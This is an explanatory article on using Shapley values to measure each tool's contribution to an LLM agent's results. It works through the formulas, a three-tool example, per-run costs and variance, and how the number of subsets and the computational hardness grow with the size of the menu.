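# Shapley values for tool selection in LLM agents: what they cost and how the cost grows with the menu

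## Tools, agents and the Shapley value

The Shapley value is a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing the result of joint work among the participants. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 in *A value for n-person games* (2009 online edition), and researchers have since applied it to profits, costs and the inputs of statistical models. *AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025) applies it to the tools of AI agents.

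An agent here is an orchestrator, made up of a large language model (LLM) and the software around it, that answers requests by choosing among tools such as web search, a calculator or a database. When an answer is right, a developer may want to know which tools contributed to it, since every available tool takes up space in the prompt and some make the results worse. The Shapley value measures each tool's contribution by comparing the agent's results under every possible selection of tools. This is expensive because the agent has to be run for each selection, and each added tool doubles the number of selections.

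### How an orchestrator uses its tools

The developer describes each tool to the model in a text definition. According to Anthropic's *Define tools*, this has a name, a description of what the tool does and when to use it, and a schema for its inputs. The provider's software puts the definitions into the prompt, the text the model reads before it writes anything. The menu is the set of tools offered for a request, and n is the number of tools in it.

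Anthropic's *How tool use works* and OpenAI's *Function calling* describe tool use as a loop with nearly the same steps. The application sends the model the user's request and the menu of tools. The model replies with an answer or with one or more tool calls. A tool call is a short structured text that names a tool and supplies its inputs, such as a weather lookup for Paris. Ordinary software, not the model, runs the operation and adds the output to the conversation, which goes back to the model. The model may then make more calls or write its final answer.

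So a tool has two ways of affecting the answer. Its output reaches the model only after a call, but its definition usually sits in the prompt from the start, whether or not the model ever calls it. (OpenAI's tool search is an exception: it holds rarely used definitions back until the model looks for them.)

### Why a log of calls is not enough

Most developers already have logs of which tools the model called. Horovicz argues that these logs don't show how much each tool mattered, and later experiments support this.

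Many tool calls don't immediately change the agent's answer. In *ToolGate*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that answers questions about images using tools such as text readers and object detectors. They made the model commit to an answer just before and just after each of 15,782 tool calls. The call left the answer unchanged in 78.3% of cases, corrected a wrong answer in 11.8%, and made a right answer wrong in 9.9%. This test measures only immediate effects, so some calls that left the answer unchanged may have helped later in the task. But the log contains an entry for every call, whether or not it helped, and shows only what happened after the call, not what would have happened without it. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) also found that agents called tools for questions the model could answer directly. Their method reduced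 tool calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7%.

An agent can get the right value from a tool call and still not give it as its answer. In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026), agents used a water chemistry simulator whose reports run to hundreds of thousands of characters. Some agents had the output pasted into the prompt, and others had to navigate a saved file using its outline. Both groups computed the correct value about equally often, but the agents with the outline gave it as their answer less often.

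The log can also miss a tool that greatly affects the answers. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked six models 500 questions that required no tool, once with an empty menu and once with a related but useless tool on it. The share of correct answers fell from 98.2% to 63.5% when the tool was present. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite got 99.4% right without the tool and 23.4% with it, but it called the tool in fewer than one trial in twelve, so the log would show little sign of the harm. It could name an anemometer when it had no tools, but replied that it could only provide weather information when a weather tool was on the menu. Two of the six models were almost unaffected, and none of the six is newer than 2025, so the size of the effect in current models is unknown.

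### Withholding tools and scoring the result

To find out what a tool contributes, then, a developer has to take tools away and run the agent again. A subset S is any selection of tools from the menu, including none and all (game theorists say "coalition"). A run is one complete execution of the agent on one task with one subset. The score v(S) is the number given to the agent's result when only the tools in S are available, for example the share of test questions it gets right. Since an LLM may answer the same question differently each time, v(S) is in practice an average over repeated runs. The marginal contribution of tool i to a subset S that lacks it is the change in score when i joins:

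v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)

A developer can make a tool unavailable by deleting its definition from the prompt, or by leaving the definition in and forbidding calls to it, as OpenAI's allowed-tools setting does. The experiment by Paturi and colleagues is a reason not to assume that both methods give the same score.

Removing a tool can also remove more than the developer intended. In *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?*, Khoeurn, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined an agent that answers business questions by querying a database. One of its tools translates a question into database code, and the agent sees the real names of tables and columns only in that code. They built a substitute tool that reveals the names without translating the question. In one setting, removing the translator lowered the agent's score by 6.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. This small difference combined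 two large effects, since seeing the names raised the score by 24.9 points and the translation itself lowered it by 18.3. A Shapley value for the translator would also combine these effects, because it is calculated from the same kind of removal. To measure them separately, the developer would have to enter revealing the names and translating the question as two separate tools.

The usual test is an ablation, which means removing one component, keeping everything else the same, and rerunning the system. For a tool i on a full menu N, this gives the leave-one-out score, the drop from v(N) to v(N without i). In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026), for instance, removing web search from a small orchestrator cut its score on GAIA, a benchmark of research-like questions, from 23.0 to 13.3. Its score on the AIME mathematics competition rose from 55.0 to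 58.3, which may well be chance. The single-tool score instead measures the gain from v(∅), the score with an empty menu, to v({i}).

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that an ablation result holds only for the configuration in which the removal took place. *NetAgent* (2026) reports an example from an agent that detects attacks in network traffic. Removing the agent's knowledge base of known attacks lowered F1, a combined measure of missed attacks and false alarms, by 5.39 points when trained classifiers were also available. In an unsupervised setting, the same removal lowered it by 68.94 points. This is an interaction, meaning that the knowledge base's contribution depends on which other tools are present. Neither figure is the true contribution, so some kind of average over situations seems necessary.

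### The formula and its axioms

Shapley's average runs over orders. An order is a sequence in which the tools join an empty menu one at a time, and n tools have n! orders (n × (n − 1) × … × 1). Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, defines the value by imagining that the players line up at random, with every order equally likely. A player's value is the average of what that player adds on arrival. For a tool i this is

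$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\left[v(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\}) - v(P_i^{\pi})\right]$$

where π runs over all the orders and P is the set of tools that come before i in that order.

Many orders have the same tools ahead of i, and these all repeat one marginal contribution. If the tools in S come first, they can do so in |S|! sequences, and the tools after i can follow in (n − |S| − 1)! sequences, where |S| is the number of tools in S. Collecting the repeats gives the subset form, with exactly the same result:

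$$\phi_i = \sum_{S\not\ni i} w(S)\left[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\right],\qquad w(S)=\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}$$

where S runs over the subsets that lack i, and w(S) is the share of orders in which exactly the tools in S come before i.

The single-tool score and the leave-one-out score are both terms in this sum, each with a weight of 1/n. On a menu of ten tools, each has a tenth of the total weight. The other eight tenths go to the tool's contributions at menu sizes in between, which neither score measures.

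Why this average and not some other? Shapley wrote down conditions that a division of credit ought to meet and proved that only one rule meets them all. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, lists the four that are now customary. Efficiency requires the values to add up to the whole gain from having the tools, v(N) − v(∅). Under symmetry, two tools that add the same amount to every subset receive the same value. The null player axiom gives zero to a tool that never changes any score. Additivity concerns scores that are sums of other scores: a tool's value for the total must equal the sum of its values for the parts. (Shapley himself had three axioms. As the entry *Shapley value* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics shows, his version of efficiency already covered the null player.)

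Additivity is the hardest of these axioms to defend as a matter of fairness, but it is convenient because the values for an average over 100 tasks are the averages of the values for each task. Neyman proved that strong positivity can replace it. This condition requires that a tool's value not fall if none of its marginal contributions fall. The axioms also don't account for price, so two tools that contribute equally get the same value even if one costs a hundred times as much, unless the developer includes cost in the score.

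### An example with three tools

Suppose that an agent has web search W, an encyclopedia K and a calculator C. Its questions call for arithmetic on published figures, such as how many times larger one country's population is than another's. Either W or K can supply the figures. The calculator helps only when the agent has figures to put into it. The scores are the shares of questions answered correctly:

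| none | W | K | C | WK | WC | KC | WKC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Three tools have six orders. In the order C, W, K, the calculator arrives first and adds nothing (0.10 to 0.10), web search then adds 0.80 (0.10 to 0.90), and the encyclopedia comes too late to add anything. All six work out as follows:

| Order | W adds | K adds | C adds |
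|---|---|---|---|
| W, K, C | 0.30 | 0 | 0.50 |
| W, C, K | 0.30 | 0 | 0.50 |
| K, W, C | 0 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| K, C, W | 0 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| C, W, K | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| C, K, W | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Sum | 1.40 | 1.40 | 2.00 |
| Shapley value (sum ÷ 6) | 0.233 | 0.233 | 0.333 |

The three values add up to 0.80, the gain from 0.10 to 0.90, as efficiency requires. The subset form gets there with four terms per tool. Its weights are 1/3 for joining an empty menu, 1/6 for joining either one of the other tools, and 1/3 for joining both:

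- C: 1/3 × 0 + 1/6 × 0.50 + 1/6 × 0.50 + 1/3 × 0.50 = 0.333
- W: 1/3 × 0.30 + 1/6 × 0 + 1/6 × 0.80 + 1/3 × 0 = 0.233

K has the same terms as W.

Leave-one-out gives very different values. Removing the calculator, C, lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.40, so C gets 0.50. Removing either search tool, W or K, leaves the score at 0.90 because the other can do its job, so both get zero. A developer who deleted both as worthless would be left with a score of 0.10. Single-tool scores are misleading in a different way, because they give W and K 0.30 each and C zero.

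Shapley's 1967 paper describes a market with the same structure. Some traders own a right glove and others a left glove, and gloves are worth one dollar a pair but nothing singly. With two right gloves and one left, each right-hand owner has a value of 0.167 and the left-hand owner 0.667. Shapley points out that under pure competition the good in oversupply would sell for nothing, which is also its leave-one-out score. Because Shapley values are additive, the glove market can also be used to derive the numbers above. The agent gains 0.30 as soon as it has W or K, and the two split that equally, 0.15 each. It gains a further 0.50 when it also has C. This second gain is divided as in a glove market with C as the scarce left glove, so W and K get 0.083 each and C gets 0.333. The totals are again 0.233 for W, 0.233 for K and 0.333 for C.

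Leave-one-out correctly predicts that deleting only K has no effect. W and C alone already reach 0.90, so K's Shapley value of 0.233 is not a reason to keep K. The Shapley value is a share of the credit, and a developer who uses it to decide which tools to delete can also make the wrong choice.

Substitutes like W and K occur in practice, though the clearest evidence comes from skills, which are related to tools. A skill is an instruction document that an agent reads before a task. In *What Is a Skill Worth?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) valued the rules, examples and scripts inside skills. In one real skill, removing either of two matching units barely changed the score, but removing both clearly lowered it. Across four benchmarks, their Shapley-style values added up to between 0.95 and 1.04 times the measured gain, while the leave-one-out sums ranged from −10 to 4.43 times the gain. This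 comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of the Shapley-style values, because contributions along any one order automatically add up to the full gain and the leave-one-out sums were very noisy.

Redundancy can also hide harm. *MeClear* (2026) assigns values to an agent's stored memories, two of which may mislead the agent in the same way. If only one is deleted, the other still misleads the agent, so each has a leave-one-out score of zero. Averaging each memory's effect over subsets reveals the harm, because some subsets contain only one of the two.

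Harmful players can have negative Shapley values. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) scored all 32 subsets of an agent's five components, which is enough to calculate their Shapley values exactly. Tool use as a whole counted as one component. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, tool use had a value of +0.194 and a planning module had a value of −0.057. The five values sum to 0.240, the accuracy of the agent with all five components. The best subset, which left out planning and memory, had an accuracy of 0.430.

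## What it costs to test one subset

To score one subset of tools, a developer has to run the whole agent at least once. This takes much more work than most uses of Shapley values in machine learning, which divide a prediction among its inputs. In *llmSHAP*, Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) gave a language model a list of a patient's symptoms and asked for the most likely disease. Testing a subset of symptoms took one model call, with the other symptoms deleted from the prompt. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) describes conventional model requests of this kind as single exchanges that finish in under a second. An agent run can take dozens of model calls and several minutes.

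### One run from start to finish

Suppose the developer of the three-tool agent from the earlier example wants to score the subset {W, C}, web search and the calculator. They first delete the encyclopedia's definition from the menu. They then reset the environment, meaning the files, databases and accounts that the tools can read or change, so that nothing left over from an earlier run affects this one. For a coding agent, this usually means starting a new container, an isolated copy of an operating system with the project's files in it.

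Then the agent works on the question, alternating between model calls and tool calls. Each model call is a turn. When the model stops calling tools and writes an answer, the developer's software scores it.

The number of turns is hard to predict. Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, ran Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code with two open-weight models on five benchmarks. Most combinations averaged between 12 and 62 turns per task, but one run took 786. In that run, a Gemma model with reasoning switched off kept trying to edit files, and 95% of its edits on that benchmark failed. An agent that lacks a tool it needs might get stuck similarly, so a developer testing subsets should cap the number of turns and decide in advance how to score a run that reaches the cap.

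### The cost formula

Providers charge by the token, a short piece of text that is often part of a word, and charge more for the model's output than for its input. The model retains nothing between requests, so the software must resend the entire conversation at every turn. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) points out that if an agent takes twenty exchanges to finish a task, the provider charges for its tool definitions twenty times.

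For a run of T turns with the subset S, the cost is

$$\text{cost}(S) = a\left[T\,(p + D_S) + \sum_{t=1}^{T-1}(T-t)(o_t + r_t)\right] + b\sum_{t=1}^{T} o_t + F + E + J$$

- a and b are the prices of one input token and one output token.
- p is the length of the fixed prompt, which contains the developer's instructions and the user's request.
- D_S is the combined length of the definitions of the tools in S.
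- o_t is what the model writes in turn t, including any reasoning before the tool call.
- r_t is the length of the tool results that the software adds after turn t.
- F is the tool fees, E the cost of the environment and J the cost of scoring.

The factor T − t counts the later turns in which the model rereads what turn t added to the conversation. If each turn adds the same amount, o + r, the sum is T(T − 1)/2 × (o + r). So the cost of the definitions grows in proportion to the number of turns, while the cost of the history grows roughly with the square of that number.

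Estimates of the length of a tool definition differ by a factor of about ten. *Tool Attention Is All You Need* (2026) uses a rule of thumb of 200 to 500 tokens per tool, and Anthropic's *tool search* gives 10,000 to 20,000 tokens for 50 tools, or 200 to 400 each. Definitions in real products can be much longer. In Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, 35 tools for the code-hosting site GitHub take up about 26,000 tokens. The 11 tools for the messaging service Slack take up about 21,000, or 1,900 each. With three smaller sets included, the example menu has 58 tools, whose definitions total 55,000 tokens.

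Anthropic's *Pricing* gives exact token counts for some built-in tools. On recent models, the tool for running shell commands takes 325 tokens and the one for editing text takes 974. A set of tools for controlling a web browser takes about 6,600. When a request includes any tool, Anthropic also adds a 286-token instruction to the prompt of its Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 models. The run with an empty menu therefore lacks that instruction as well as the tools.

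### What a run costs at current prices

Suppose each of the three definitions has 500 tokens and the fixed prompt has 2,000. The agent takes ten turns, writes 300 tokens in each and receives 1,200 tokens of results after each tool call. The prompt and definitions then account for 10 × 3,500 = 35,000 input tokens and the history for 45 × 1,500 = 67,500. The total is 102,500 input tokens and 3,000 output tokens. The agent also makes four web searches, and Anthropic and OpenAI both charge one cent per search.

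The table applies the late-2026 list prices in Anthropic's *Pricing* and OpenAI's *Flagship models* to this run. It excludes all discounts and the costs of scoring and the environment.

| Models | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | One run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $40.00 | $0.98 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $20.00 | $0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.2 Sol | $2.00 | $10.00 | $0.28 |
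| Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.05 |

With the cheapest models, the four searches cost more than three times as much as all the tokens. A developer who switches to a cheaper model to save money is measuring a different agent, which may call different tools and take more turns.

Small changes to the run can change the price a lot. If the agent takes twenty turns instead of ten, the cost on Fable 5.2 rises from $0.98 to $3.12, even with the same four searches. Replacing its three tool definitions with the 58-tool menu, which takes 55,000 tokens, raises the cost of a ten-turn run to $5.26. Long documents can add even more. Anthropic estimates that an average web page has about 2,500 tokens and the PDF of a research paper about 125,000. If such a PDF enters the conversation after the first of ten turns, the agent sends it nine times, which costs $9.00 on Fable 5.2.

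Measurements of real agents also show far more input than output. Yuan and colleagues found average input-to-output ratios between 54 and 560. *Your prompt is 3% of the tokens* (Ward, 2026) reports one run of a planning agent that read about 9.9 million tokens and wrote 30,000. At the current full price of Claude Sonnet 5.5, that run would cost about $20. Prompt caching, which discounts repeated text, would reduce the cost considerably, but it doesn't reduce the number of tokens the model processes (*FlowPlan*, 2026). The imbalance is smaller in systems where agents mostly talk to one another. *Tokenomics* (Salim and Khatoonabadi, 2026) found that input was 54% of all tokens in a simulated software company made up of several agents.

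A smaller menu reduces the cost of tool definitions, but it may not make the whole run cheaper. Each tool is in half of all subsets, so on average a subset has half of the full menu's definition tokens. An agent with no tools may answer in one turn, which costs about three cents in the example, but an agent that lacks one important tool may take longer. Yuan and colleagues found that failed runs usually built up longer histories than successful ones. With one Qwen model on a set of command-line tasks, failures averaged 79,200 tokens and successes averaged 44,400. Some of that gap is probably because harder tasks both take longer and fail more often. Still, multiplying the cost of a full-menu run by the number of subsets gives only a rough estimate, and a few trial runs with tools missing would improve it.

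Both companies discount requests that can wait. Anthropic takes 50% off token prices for batched requests, and OpenAI takes 30% off eligible background requests with a two-hour completion window and 40% off those with an eight-hour window. These discounts suit one-call evaluations better than agent runs. When the developer's own software executes the tools, each turn has to wait for the one before it, so ten turns with the two-hour window could take up to twenty hours. The developer can still test many subsets at the same time.

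### Time

*AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) timed 144 runs of a coding agent on real software problems. The median run took 8.1 minutes. Starting the container and the agent took 31–48% of the time, the model 40–45% and the tools the rest.

Other measurements seem to disagree about which part is slowest. Yuan and colleagues attribute 71–98% of run time to the model, and *JS$^2$* (2026) reports 60% to nearly 100% across web search and coding tasks. But *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* reports that one agent's simulated desktop took over 70% of the time, and that running experiments took 90% of a research agent's time. The kind of task and the choice of what to count explain much of the difference. When Zheng and colleagues left out start-up time, tools took an average of 20% of the remaining time with one model and 35% with the other. That is not far from the maximum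 of 29% that Yuan and colleagues' figures leave for everything except the model. Anyone testing subsets has to count start-up time, because every run needs a clean environment.

Average tool times are a poor guide for planning because a few calls take most of the time. In *TraceLab* (2026), a study of coding agents, the average tool call took 16.8 seconds. Among the calls made by Claude, 70% finished in under a second, while the 4.9% that lasted more than a minute accounted for 92% of total tool time. *SPORK* (2026) found a similar pattern on BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web searches. The median call there took 1.19 seconds, but one in twenty took 70 seconds or more. A subset that leaves out a slow tool may therefore take much less time to test.

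Runs with different subsets are independent, so a developer can do many at once. Memory limits how many in Zheng and colleagues' setup, where a machine with 128 gigabytes could hold only 32 to 64 agents if it reserved enough memory for each one's peak use.

### Tools with side effects

Some tools change things outside the conversation. The eight tools in Horovicz's experiments include ones that book hotels, set alarms and add reminders. Testing all 256 subsets of that menu would make the hotel tool available in 128 runs, and with a live booking system the agent could make a reservation in any of them. Tools that send mail, pay invoices or delete files carry the same risk.

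The usual solution is a stand-in that accepts the same inputs, records what the agent tried to do and returns a realistic confirmation. The score then depends on how realistic the stand-in is. If the real mail system rejects one address in ten and the stand-in accepts them all, the mail tool will look more useful than it is.

Even a tool that is safe to call twice can make a comparison between runs unfair. If one run sets an alarm for seven o'clock, setting it again may do no harm, but an agent that finds it already set in the next run has an easier task. The developer therefore has to reset the stand-ins between runs, along with everything else.

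### The choice of score sets the price

So far, v(S) has required a complete run. Whether it really does depends on what the developer wants to explain.

The cheapest option is to score only the model's first decision. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) describes tool selection as picking the tool with the highest probability given the user's query and the tool descriptions. The score can be the probability that the first call goes to a particular tool, such as web search. This takes about one model call per subset, which in the example costs about three cents on Fable 5.2 instead of 98. No tool runs, so there are no tool fees or side effects, and the developer doesn't need an environment. If the provider doesn't reveal the probability, or the model reasons before it chooses, the developer has to repeat the first turn several times and count how often the model picks that tool.

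This score shows how the definitions on the menu affect which tool the model calls first, but not whether the call was useful or what happened later in the run. Suppose the model calls web search first 90% of the time when search is the only tool, and 50% of the time when the encyclopedia is also available. With these two tools as the players, web search has a Shapley value of 0.70 and the encyclopedia −0.20. The encyclopedia's value is negative because adding it makes the model call search first less often, though the answers may be just as good as before.

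Another option is to compare final answers. Horovicz converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and scores a subset by how similar its answer is to the one produced with everything included. Naudot and colleagues do the same. For an agent, this requires a full run, but comparing the answers takes little compute and the developer doesn't need to know the right answer. The values show which tools shaped the agent's answer, whether or not it was correct. If removing a faulty calculator corrects a wrong answer, the new answer is less similar to the original, so the calculator gets a positive value for having caused the mistake.

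Task success avoids this problem, because a tool that causes mistakes lowers the score. It also needs a full run and a way to recognise success. For a question with a known answer, comparing the agent's answer with it is enough. Coding benchmarks such as SWE-bench run tests on the agent's finished code, which takes extra computing time. For open-ended work, the developer may use a second model as a judge. A judge that reads 2,000 tokens and writes 100 costs half a cent at Sonnet 5.5's prices, so the run is still the main expense. Pass/fail scoring gives little information per run. It doesn't show why the agent failed, and it gives no credit to a tool that makes correct answers clearer or better supported.

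A developer deciding which tools to keep needs to measure task success or something close to it. First-call probability is a better measure for someone rewriting tool descriptions. Full runs also record which tool the agent called first, so a developer measuring task success can collect first-call data without extra runs.

### Randomness and repeated runs

Zheng and colleagues ran one coding task three times with the same setup. The runs took 402, 222 and 259 seconds and produced entirely different changes to the code. If results vary this much with the same menu, a difference between two menus may be due to chance.

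Averaging over a whole benchmark doesn't remove the variation. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* reports that across 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, single-run success rates varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to zero should make the model always pick its most probable next token, but success rates still vary. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), which repeated each evaluation ten times, reports that the variation sometimes increased at temperature zero. Not every model lets developers set the temperature to zero, and Salim and Khatoonabadi had to use a fixed temperature of 1.0 for GPT-5.

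*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) recommends several runs per task and a power analysis, a calculation of how many runs it takes to detect a difference of a given size. A similar calculation for Shapley values is short when the menu has three tools. Each of the eight subset scores appears exactly once in the formula for a given tool. Four of them have a weight of 1/3 or −1/3: the scores for no tools, for the tool alone, for the other two together and for all three. The remaining four have a weight of 1/6 or −1/6. The random error in the Shapley value depends on the squares of these weights, which add up to

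$$4\times\frac{1}{9} + 4\times\frac{1}{36} = \frac{20}{36}$$

A pass/fail result with success probability q has variance q(1 − q), which is at most 0.25. With m independent runs per subset, the variance of the Shapley value is therefore at most (20/36) × 0.25/m, or 0.139/m. Reaching a standard error of 0.05, which is a variance of 0.0025, takes up to 56 runs per subset, or 448 runs for all eight.

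If every run cost as much as the one in the example, 448 runs would cost about $440 on Fable 5.2, $123 on Sonnet 5.5 and $23 on Haiku 5.5. At 8.1 minutes each, they would take 60 hours run one after another, or about two hours with 32 running at a time. Halving the standard error takes four times as many runs.

The figure of 56 assumes that every subset succeeds half the time, which is the worst case. With the success rates of the earlier example, 30 runs per subset, or 240 in total, would be enough to reach a standard error of 0.05. But that isn't precise enough for the developer to be confident whether the calculator or web search contributed more. Their values in that example are 0.333 and 0.233, and the gap of 0.10 between them would have a standard error of 0.074.

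A developer can also spread the runs over different questions, giving each subset the same 56 questions once each. The standard error of the average Shapley value over those questions is still at most 0.05. This is usually a better use of the money for someone designing a menu, because it covers more of what users ask. However, the estimate for any single question is very imprecise, because each subset has answered it only once.

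Randomness can also break the efficiency axiom, which says that the values add up to v(N) − v(∅). The axiom holds because the scores of all the other subsets cancel out. For instance, the score for web search alone is multiplied by 1/3 in the value of web search and by −1/6 in each of the values of the encyclopedia and the calculator. These terms add up to zero if all three calculations use the same score. But if the developer reruns the agent for each calculation and gets 0.45, 0.35 and 0.40, the terms add up to 0.025, and the three values no longer sum to the measured gain.

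Naudot and colleagues analysed this problem for model inputs such as symptoms. They proved that storing one answer per subset and reusing it wherever the subset appears preserves efficiency, symmetry and the null player axiom. It also reduces the number of calls. With three players, making a fresh call for every term would take 24 calls, while storing the answers takes 8. However, the result looks more certain than it is, because a stored answer may be atypical by chance and the final values would not show this.

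They also considered averaging several model calls whenever a subset's score is needed. This makes the values more stable but doesn't guarantee that they add up, because two averages of separate calls will still usually differ a little.

The developer can get both advantages by running each subset 56 times, storing the average and using that one number in every tool's calculation. The proof works for any fixed score, including an average. The values therefore add up exactly to the difference between the measured averages for the full and empty menus, and the spread of the 56 individual results gives the standard error to report alongside them.

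## How the number of subsets grows with the menu

An empty menu has one subset. Each added tool doubles the number of subsets, because every existing subset then comes in two versions, with and without the new tool. A menu of n tools therefore has 2^n subsets.

Exact enumeration needs only one stored score for each subset, so it takes far less computation than testing every order separately. Ten tools have 1,024 subsets but 3,628,800 orders.

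The table assumes one run per subset, with each run costing $0.10 and taking one minute. That price is between the $0.05 for the cheapest models and the $0.28 for Sonnet 5.5 in the earlier example.

| Tools | Subsets | Cost | Time, one run at a time | Time, 1,000 runs at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | $3.20 | 32 minutes | 1 minute |
| 8 | 256 | $25.60 | 4.3 hours | 1 minute |
| 10 | 1,024 | $102 | 17 hours | 2 minutes |
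| 20 | 1,048,576 | $105,000 | 2 years | 17 hours |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | $107 million | 2,000 years | 2 years |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | $110 billion | 2.1 million years | 2,100 years |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10^30 | $1.3 × 10^29 | 2.4 × 10^24 years | 2.4 × 10^21 years |

Cheaper runs don't help much. Halving the price of a run lets a developer add exactly one tool for the same money, and a thousandfold cut adds about ten. At $0.10 a run, a developer can run every subset of a 13-tool menu for $1,000, or of a 23-tool menu for $1 million.

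### Tool definitions and repeated runs

Each added tool slightly more than doubles the total cost, because it doubles the number of runs and also lengthens the average prompt. Each of the n tools is in half of the subsets, or 2^(n−1), so the runs together send n × 2^(n−1) tool definitions per turn. That is 5,120 definitions for ten tools and 11,264 for eleven, which is 2.2 times as many.

Tool definitions are only part of the cost of a run, so the total cost grows more slowly than the cost of the definitions. In the earlier ten-turn example on Sonnet 5.5, a run costs 24.5 cents without any definitions, and each 500-token definition adds one cent. The average subset contains half the tools on the menu, so the average run costs 29.5 cents with a menu of ten tools and 30 cents with a menu of eleven. Running every subset of ten tools costs $302, and running every subset of eleven costs $614,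 or 2.03 times as much. These figures assume that the number of turns stays the same, which it may not.

Randomness adds less to the cost of large menus than one might expect. With three tools, the worst case required 56 runs per subset for a standard error of 0.05. The same calculation for n tools gives a sum of squared weights of

$$\frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\frac{1}{\binom{n-1}{k}}$$

where the binomial coefficient is the number of ways to choose k of the other n − 1 tools. This sum falls as n rises, because each value is then an average over more scores and their random errors partly cancel. Five tools need at most 22 runs per subset, or 704 in total. Ten tools need 5 per subset, or 5,120 in total. With twenty tools, a single run per subset already gives a standard error of about 0.05. However, the same total gain is then shared among twenty tools, so many of their values may be smaller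 than the error.

### Why no subset can be left out

Could a developer skip some of the subsets and still get exact values? Without further knowledge of how the agent behaves, no. The score v(S) enters the formula for tool i with the weight

$$\frac{(|S|-1)!\,(n-|S|)!}{n!}\ \text{ if } i \in S, \qquad -\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\ \text{ if } i \notin S$$

and neither weight is ever zero. Suppose that a developer scores every subset but one. Two agents could have the same scores on all of those subsets and differ only on the last one, and their Shapley values would differ too. No calculation from the available scores can show which of the two agents the developer has.

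A single missing score usually matters very little. On a menu of ten tools, raising the score of one five-tool subset by 0.50 raises the Shapley values of those five tools by 0.0004 each and lowers those of the other five by the same amount. Estimates from a sample of subsets can therefore be good, though not exact. The errors become serious when a method ignores most of the subsets.

Leave-one-out and single-tool scores do ignore most of them. Even a developer who has both kinds, along with the scores for the full and empty menus, can't calculate the Shapley values of four or more tools. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CASI*, proved this for search queries that an agent issues together, but the proof applies to any players:

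1. With four or more players, there is at least one subset T that has at least two members and leaves out at least two players.
2. T is therefore not the empty set, a single player, the full set or the full set minus one player, so none of the known scores is the score of T.
3. Change the score of T by some amount δ and leave every other score alone. All the known scores stay the same.
4. The value of each player in T changes by δ × (|T| − 1)!(n − |T|)!/n!, which is not zero. The same known scores are therefore compatible with different Shapley values.

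With three tools there is no such subset, because every subset is either empty, full, a single tool or the full menu minus one.

Two agents can have the same single-tool, leave-one-out and full-menu scores but very different Shapley values. Suppose an agent with four tools can solve a task with any three of them but not with fewer. By symmetry, each tool has a Shapley value of 0.25. A second agent also succeeds with any three tools, but needs only two if one of them is web search. Its Shapley values are 0.50 for web search and 0.167 for each of the other three. Both agents have single-tool scores of 0, leave-one-out scores of 0 and a full-menu score of 1. Their scores differ only on two-tool subsets.

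### When the form of the score is known

The argument doesn't apply if the developer already knows something about the scores of the missing subsets. The simplest case is an additive score, where each tool adds the same amount whatever else is on the menu. Then, as Cheng and colleagues note, the single-tool score, the leave-one-out score and the Shapley value are all equal. The developer only needs to score the empty menu and each of the n tools alone, which makes 21 scores for a menu of twenty.

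*Variance Allocation and Shapley Value* (2016) gives a less trivial case from statistics. The players are random quantities, such as the returns on investments, and the score of a subset is the variance of its members' sum. That variance has one term for each player and one for each pair. The Shapley value splits each pair's term equally between the two players, so a player's value is its own variance plus its covariances with all the others. Computing these values takes a number of steps that grows as a power of n rather than as 2^n.

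If tools interacted only in pairs, a developer could use the same method. Twenty tools would require 211 scores: one for the empty menu, 20 for single tools and 190 for pairs. But tools can also interact in larger groups, as they do in the earlier agent with web search, an encyclopedia and a calculator. Predicting that agent's full-menu score from the smaller subsets gives 1.40, or 140% of questions answered correctly. The prediction counts the calculator's gain of 0.50 twice, once with web search and once with the encyclopedia, although the agent can gain it only once.

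### Computational hardness

Computer scientists have also shown that exact Shapley values can be hard to calculate even when the scoring rule is completely known. Their results concern games with a short description, such as weighted voting games, in which each player has a number of votes and a subset wins if its votes reach a quota. The votes and the quota describe the whole game, and checking whether a subset wins only requires adding up its votes and comparing the total with the quota.

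In such a game, a player's Shapley value is the share of orders in which that player's arrival turns a losing group into a winning one, so calculating it means counting those orders. Deng and Papadimitriou proved in 1994 that this is #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem of counting solutions that a computer can check quickly. No known method solves such problems in time that grows only as a power of the input's length, and most researchers believe that none exists. *Shapley Meets Shapley* (2013) notes that in weighted voting games it is NP-complete even to check whether a player's value differs from zero, which for tools would be like asking whether a tool ever makes any difference.

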